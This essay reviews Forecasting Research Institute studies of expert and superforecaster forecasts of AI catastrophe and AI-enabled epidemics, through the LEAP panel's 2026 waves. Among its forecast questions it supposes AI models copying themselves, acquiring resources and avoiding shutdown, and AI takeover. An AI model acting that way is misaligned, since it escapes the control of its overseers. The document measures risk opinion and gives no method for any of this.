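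Participants argued on a private forum and met one-to-one by video every two weeks. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked together for questions that might change their minds. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most attended three sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. FRI paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

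| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, which is roughly what one would expect if the group's views had not changed. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which accounted for more than half of the fall in the group's mean. Another participant had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", so that person's lower forecast did not clearly reflect less worry.

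Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched what the other side had written about its own position. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach, and a few participants complained that the other group had missed their point.

According to one participant, skeptics tended to see extinction as requiring a long chain of failures, while the concerned group tended to see survival as requiring a long chain of successes. Suppose there are four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of failing. If extinction requires all four to fail, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If one failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Two people could therefore agree about every step and still disagree this much about the probability of extinction. Learning more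 about any single step would do little to settle whether one failure is enough.

Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a reader who otherwise shared the concerned group's probabilities objected to the focus on extinction, which the reader thought perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. FRI had asked about one wider outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The ratio between the medians was much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was larger.

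### What would change their minds

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would shift someone's forecast for 2100. FRI asked everyone for a ten-minute forecast on 33 of them and developed a few into questions that deserved an hour. Almost all would be settled by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe their answers implied if it didn't. A useful crux has to be fairly likely as well as important, because people learn little when an alarming event that almost certainly wouldn't happen doesn't happen.

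The best shared crux concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory? Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, under the invented names Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so they would disagree more than before. If METR didn't, Yael would come down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Their combined estimate of the chance of such a finding was about 22%, which gives an expected gap of

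0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or one point less than they started with. On the logarithmic scale that FRI used to measure disagreement, the reduction was 5.35%. Even this small convergence came mostly from the case where nothing alarming happens and the worried person relaxes.

FRI did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so the cruxes together might explain more of the gap than any single crux does. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the starting medians were 0.1% and 25%.

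| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
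| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If forecasters whose judgment you trust become much more worried, something has probably happened that would worry you too, so this need not be simple deference. But the trust did not extend to the other camp. The median skeptic would not have changed their forecast at all if leading alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, had halved their estimates. The concerned group would have reacted strongly, so settling that question would on average have widened the gap between the groups.

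The last two rows matter most for interpreting trends in risk estimates. Skeptics said they would put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematics problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group would have been slightly less worried with the breakthrough (20%) than without it (23.75%). Faster economic growth would not have changed the estimate of the median person in either group. Both groups said in 2023, before the events, that this kind of progress would not change their estimates much, so flat estimates afterward would be consistent with their stated views.

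FRI asked how likely world output was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The skeptics gave this a 2% chance and the concerned group 43%, and the two groups' individual answers did not overlap. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI able to produce that much wealth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought people could get that much use out of AI only if they had learned to control it.

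All these conditional answers are unstable. FRI asked the concerned group how likely existential catastrophe would be if there were two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the group's median was 37%. When FRI asked again and gave them an hour, the median was 17%, below their starting figure, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants had also mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered them because of policy.

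Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking (90% for the skeptics, 88% for the concerned group). FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The groups were closer on these over longer horizons. The skeptics' median was 7.6% before 2100 and 30% over the next thousand years, while the concerned group's was 35% and 40%. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. The skeptics' low figure for this century therefore largely reflects a belief that the world changes slowly, so it is worth checking their record on the speed of AI progress.

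### The AI milestones that came due by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, and FRI published its check of the forecasts that September. Four of the results concerned well-known tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities for what actually happened:

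| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. Language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who did not foresee this was likely to be wrong on all four results, so the four mistakes are not independent.

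The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of existing trends. Such rules do well when many questions are about rare events that then don't occur. They would also do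 well on extinction every year until it happened, so how forecasters compare with them over three years is poor evidence about risks later in the century.

Underestimating AI progress implies underestimating the danger only if the low risk estimates depended on slow progress. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance. If they became certain of it, but still thought it equally dangerous and saw no danger without it, their risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12% divided by 0.9). Their estimate was low mostly because of what they expected to happen after powerful AI arrived. That depended on views such as how hard it is to kill everyone and how well governments would respond, which an AI's medal in mathematics does not test.

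Slowness did matter to some skeptics, though. One said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because AI would first have to reach superhuman ability, then become misaligned, and then take a long time to try to kill everybody. If the first step comes decades early, more of the dangerous period falls before 2100, and a forecaster who reasons this way should raise their estimate. The benchmark forecasts of the XPT's 88 superforecasters don't show which kind of reasoning was more common among them. It is better to ask people again, as FRI has done since 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

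The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Neither people who are worried about these risks nor those who are not can therefore claim that better forecasters agree with them. The result also weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of participants who did best at reciprocal scoring. The test is limited because the resolved questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, so a participant could do well overall while being wrong about AI.

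More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### AI and human-caused epidemics

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% when participants were asked to assume that by early 2026 an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone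 wrong. The superforecasters' answers were similar. The forecasters then learned that AI had already reached that level on the test.

The death threshold here is far lower than for AI catastrophe, which would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths. Covid-19 passed the threshold many times over. The 0.3% also includes epidemics in which AI plays no part, and it is the risk for a single year. A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 20% over 75 years, and 1.5% a year adds up to about 68%, so the 0.3% is not comparable to the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100.

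Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can consistently give the capability at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The participants did think the capability unlikely to come so soon, and most expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

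Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 was now about five times their baseline. In a later FRI survey, conducted some time after August 2025 and reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys used different mixes of people, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but the unchanged median is still hard to reconcile with a fivefold rise.

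Expected safeguards could be part of the reason. In the July study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. Forecasters who expect such measures might leave their overall estimate unchanged even after a dangerous capability arrives. A high score on a written test may also have seemed less alarming once it happened than it had as a hypothetical, since it doesn't show that a beginner with an AI model can do the laboratory work.

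An experiment by the nonprofit Active Site tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. All three were finished by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The forecasters had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

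Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the experiment's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of an outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The experiment may not explain the whole fall, because the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then. The proportional change was larger than eight weeks of debate had produced in either camp of the adversarial collaboration.

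Parry and colleagues also asked what result in a future trial would raise the estimate again. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. But the forecasters' median prediction was that only 7% of the group with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

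## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026 and its June 2026 risk forecasts

FRI recruited people for its earlier studies one project at a time, which made it hard to follow anyone's views for more than a few months. In June 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer five or six questions about AI roughly once a month. FRI plans to run the panel for at least three years and to repeat some questions, so it can tell whether forecasts shift because members change their minds or because new people join. The panel's forecasts of AI catastrophe come from its ninth wave, in May and June 2026.

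### Who is on the panel

When FRI introduced the panel in November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks.

FRI looked for people a government would be likely to consult. It invited the most-cited authors in AI, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists who study new technology, people who had helped build major AI models, and research staff at policy institutes. It also let invitees recommend others and invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the hundred most influential people in AI, 12 of whom took part. LEAP's experts are far fewer and generally more prominent than ESPAI's respondents, and many do not build or study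 AI systems themselves.

Of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's lists, 280 completed a survey. This 7% response rate is about half of ESPAI's. Respondents also differed from FRI's original target group. FRI found ties to effective altruism among 28% of respondents but only 14% of the target group, and 8% of respondents worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of the target group. FRI therefore weights the answers, which brings the effective altruism share to 12% and the laboratory share to 16%.

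Murphy and colleagues report that this weighting made no meaningful difference to their results, which covered AI's capabilities and adoption. Weighting could matter much more for forecasts of catastrophe, because FRI counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having ties to effective altruism. If FRI weighted the risk forecasts in the same way, it more than halved the influence of a group that includes the people who study AI risk professionally. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe the original target group, but it probably lowers the risk figure.

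The panel also has 60 of the 67 superforecasters FRI invited, and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public participants had already worked hard on earlier FRI studies, so they are probably more careful than typical survey respondents. FRI weights the public's answers to match the US population.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, while members of the public get $8 a survey. FRI also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The number of experts who finished a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, then by only 4% from the second to the third.

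On most questions in those waves, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts, and differences among the four kinds of expert were rarely statistically significant. As the XPT had shown, similar forecasts on these questions don't mean that the groups would agree about risk.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Many of LEAP's questions are conditional on one of three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them that way. A system counts as able to do a task if it is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's pay.

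In the **slow** scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a good literature review but rarely solves a hard problem in a new way. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The novels it writes need heavy rewriting. Some household robots can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

In the **moderate** scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost any freelance programming job that takes up to five days, replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff, and write a novel that a mainstream publisher would accept with normal editing. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

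In the **rapid** scenario, AI matches or surpasses the most capable people. No freelance programmer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days. AI can write a prize-winning novel, adapt it into a film and run the publishing company. Robots can fix the plumbing in an unfamiliar house while doing the dishes.

Even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress after 2025. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that respondents had no option for a world in which AI more or less stopped improving, and that the lowest option might pull their expectations upward. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had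 already come true. Even so, the "slow" risk forecasts do not describe the danger if AI stagnates, and they allow for any amount of progress after 2030.

### The error in the scenario question

The launch report originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance. FRI had not asked for those probabilities. It had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress. Bouchard noticed the problem, and a blogger who writes as titotal took it up with FRI. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the report had run together:

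- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

FRI asked for the share, but it described the question in a footnote as one about the probability of the panel's choice, and in the main text it reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

These questions can have quite different answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

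0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

FRI scores these answers by squared error, so 35% is also her best answer. If FRI scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out during a survey, especially after reading more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. Titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents were answering.

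By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a panel vote would give it a result to score forecasts against. This reasoning resembles the case for reciprocal scoring. Titotal accepts that scoring has value and that the error affected only one of 18 questions, but would have asked for the probability directly and added a question that could be scored.

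### What had changed by spring 2026

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists divided 100% among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare inventions by their overall impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average level that people expected, counting only those who answered both times:

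| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The same people answered the same question both times, so the rise, though modest, is good evidence that opinion changed. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended slightly above where the experts had started.

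The scale measures how much the world changes, not how dangerous the change is, so the Industrial Revolution and a ruinous war could both rank high on it. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

FRI also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave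 an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. A person with the experts' median answers would give that an 80% chance, so her overall probability of AGI would reach 50% only when her conditional forecast reached 62.5%. That would be around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The dates don't show that timelines had shortened, because FRI had no earlier LEAP answer to compare them with.

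Near-term progress was outpacing some of the panel's expectations. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. On 20 April, the longest task any model could finish with 80% reliability was about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected them by 2028. Both forecasts imply faster progress, at least in programming, than the slow scenario, in which AI can do only about half of eight-hour programming jobs by the end of 2030.

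### AI catastrophe in slow and rapid worlds

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI used its usual definition of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
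| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes the rapid-progress world as roughly five times as dangerous as the slow-progress one. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. This makes sense because under slow progress AI remains fairly weak until 2030 and has little opportunity to kill hundreds of millions of people before then.

The 2% for a slow world is perhaps the more surprising figure, because slow progress until 2030 still leaves 70 years for AI to become extremely capable, and the median expert thought AGI likely this century. Experts seem to believe that powerful AI would be much less dangerous if it arrived gradually. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill a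 tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

FRI also asked about catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for catastrophe from AI alone. FRI then calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

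A rough calculation suggests that experts expected AI progress to have little effect on the risk from other causes. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the 10% risk from AI from the 15% total leaves about five percentage points for other causes. In the slow scenario, if the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which also leaves about five points. These results are approximate because subtracting one median from another does not necessarily give the median of the difference.

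The shares also depend on which catastrophes forecasters attribute to AI. FRI asked about catastrophes that AI directly caused, but forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to disaster, so that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the main non-AI dangers were serious on their own. If a government started a nuclear war after an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack, one panelist might count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one, even if they agreed on how likely the war was.

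### Smaller harms and political change

Respondents in the same wave also forecast much smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

Assuming such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Combined with the experts' overall probability of the event, this implies about a 31% chance by 2035 and a 16% chance by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a mistake that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

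The threshold for a catastrophe is about 16 million times the 50 deaths in this question, so the 62% forecast is almost no help in estimating the larger risk. The forecast is more relevant to the argument that warnings will come first. If smaller disasters prompt strong safety rules, the panel's forecasts leave a fair chance that they will do so well before 2050. But a power grid failure might lead only to better protection for power grids and do little to reduce the dangers that could kill a tenth of humanity.

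The experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected early action cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and new EU enforcement powers due in August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace regulation, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

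On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not settle the question about government action, because Anthropic had already released the models. But it was a stronger step than many forecasters who doubted the government would act had in mind. The panel's risk forecasts do not reflect it.

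The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be under authoritarian rule in 2040, a kind of harm that FRI's definition of catastrophe leaves out. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and superforecaster expected the number to remain at about two. If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. A lasting dictatorship could count as disempowerment, or as an "extremely bad" outcome in ESPAI, without adding to LEAP's catastrophe figure.

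Forecasters also expected more cybercrime, but the speed of AI progress made proportionally far less difference to the experts' forecast than it did to their catastrophe forecast. Americans reported losses of almost $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion, about one and a half times as much, if it was rapid. Many expected convincing fakes and personalised messages to drive the losses.

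### An approximate overall figure

The forecasts for slow and rapid worlds do not directly answer the question in most other surveys, which is how likely AI catastrophe is overall. To combine them, one needs the probability of each scenario and a risk for the moderate one. The closest thing to scenario probabilities is the expected vote from summer 2025, with 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. That leaves 49% for moderate progress. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

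P(C) = 0.28 × P(C if slow) + 0.49 × P(C if moderate) + 0.23 × P(C if rapid)

The risk in the moderate world should be no lower than in the slow one and no higher than in the rapid one. A natural guess is that it rises by the same factor at each step from slow to moderate to rapid. For 2100, with a slow risk of 2% and a rapid risk of 10%, the moderate risk would be the square root of 2% × 10%, or about 4.5%.

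| Assumption about the moderate world | Overall, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as the slow world | 0.29% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| In between, by equal factors | 0.39% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| As dangerous as the rapid world | 0.74% | 3.9% | 7.8% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) gives experts' overall forecasts from the ninth wave as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These are very close to the lowest row and a little below the middle one. If the same pattern held for 2100, the overall figure would be about 4%, so 4% to 5% is a fair estimate.

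The faulty scenario question has little effect on the estimated risk by 2100. The forecasts for the slow and rapid worlds are eight percentage points apart, so moving ten points of probability from the slow world to the rapid one adds only 0.8 points to the risk. The scenario votes were also almost a year old by June 2026, and the panel had since come to expect more from AI. But even if half of the slow world's 28% moved to the rapid world, the middle estimate would rise only from 5.1% to about 6.2%.

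Using medians in the formula is a more basic problem. The formula is correct for each person and for means across a group, but medians do not have to obey it. Take three experts in a simplified world where AI progress is either slow or rapid:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2% | 10% | 2.4% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
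| C | 60% | 10% | 40% | 28% |

The median chance of rapid progress is 20%, and the median risks are 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. Putting these into the formula gives 3.6%, although the median of the three overall risks is 2.4%. The mean is much higher, at almost 11%, because expert C thinks rapid progress is both more likely and more dangerous than the others do. LEAP's scenario weights are averages, while its risks are medians. FRI could avoid the problem by applying the formula to each panelist's forecasts separately and then taking the median.

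### Why the XPT's experts gave a higher figure

AI experts in the XPT put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while LEAP's experts put it at roughly 4% to 5%. Different expectations about the speed of progress can explain at most part of the gap, because the median for LEAP's experts would have been only 10% even if they had been certain of rapid progress.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
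|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts overall, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | about 4–5% |

The experts' forecasts for 2030 are almost the same, at 0.35% in the XPT and 0.3% in LEAP, but the XPT's covered just over eight years and LEAP's about four and a half. Spread evenly over those periods, the risk is about 0.04% a year in the XPT and between 0.06% and 0.07% in LEAP. So LEAP's experts saw slightly more danger per year in the near future, but much less over the whole century.

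The two groups are too different to conclude from this that experts had become less worried about the long run. The XPT's figure comes from 30 people, each with some expertise in AI, who had volunteered for months of discussion about existential risk. LEAP's panel is much larger, includes economists and policy researchers, and did not require members to be interested in extinction. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. The share of LEAP's experts with ties to the movement was 28% before weighting and 12% afterwards, even though FRI deliberately defined such ties broadly.

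A different mix of people could produce a gap like this without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that in each of two groups, 80% of the experts with such ties and 30% of the others put the risk at 10% or more. If 42% of the first group have ties, 51% of its members give 10% or more, so its median is at least 10%. If 12% of the second group have ties, only 36% of its members give 10% or more, so its median is below 10%.

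The way FRI collected the answers may also have mattered. The XPT's experts revised their forecasts over months of debate, while LEAP's median expert spent less than ten minutes on each question in the first waves. LEAP also asked people to consider slow and rapid worlds in the same survey, which may have led them to make the two forecasts differ more. It is hard to know whether these differences raise or lower the overall figure. The AI experts' extinction forecast fell during the XPT, so longer discussion does not obviously explain why their catastrophe forecast was higher than LEAP's.

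Forecasts of economic growth are some further evidence that the groups see AI differently. XPT experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In LEAP's tenth wave, experts who assumed rapid AI progress expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The two forecasts are not equivalent, because high growth is less likely in one given year than at some point in the century. But LEAP's experts do seem to expect a less dramatic transformation, even when they assume that AI can outdo the best human workers.

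### The tenth wave and forecasts by AI models

The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about the benefits of AI and did not repeat the catastrophe question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

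These forecasts are consistent with the 10% risk of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid, because a median describes the middle of the possible outcomes and a one-in-ten disaster can leave it almost unchanged. The same expert can reasonably expect people to live ten years longer and also think there is a 10% chance that AI kills hundreds of millions of people. Readers would miss that danger if they read only the tenth wave, and the ninth wave alone might lead them to conclude wrongly that experts expected rapid progress to be bad overall.

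In September the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also began publishing catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system in which several leading models search the web, read sources and give probabilities with short explanations. The system runs every week and includes forecasts for faster and slower AI progress. On FRI's own forecasting test, the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters.

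AIRO may help show how particular news affects a forecast, since FRI can ask the models the same questions every week, which would tire a human panel. However, its forecasts cannot extend LEAP's series, because they come from models rather than people. They could also change because FRI replaced one model with another. To measure a trend in human opinion, FRI would have to ask the panel the ninth wave's catastrophe questions again and compare the answers of the people who responded both times, as it did for AI's impact by 2040.

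## Other polls of experts, 2025 to late 2026

ESPAI's respondents gave human extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5%. Other polls of AI experts from the same period have headline figures ranging from 3% to 34%. Most of the spread comes from differences in who was polled and what they were asked.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk. The team presents this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in the media and in policy.

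The paper came out in March 2026, but respondents answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024. When the first results appeared in spring 2025, Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the answers predated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

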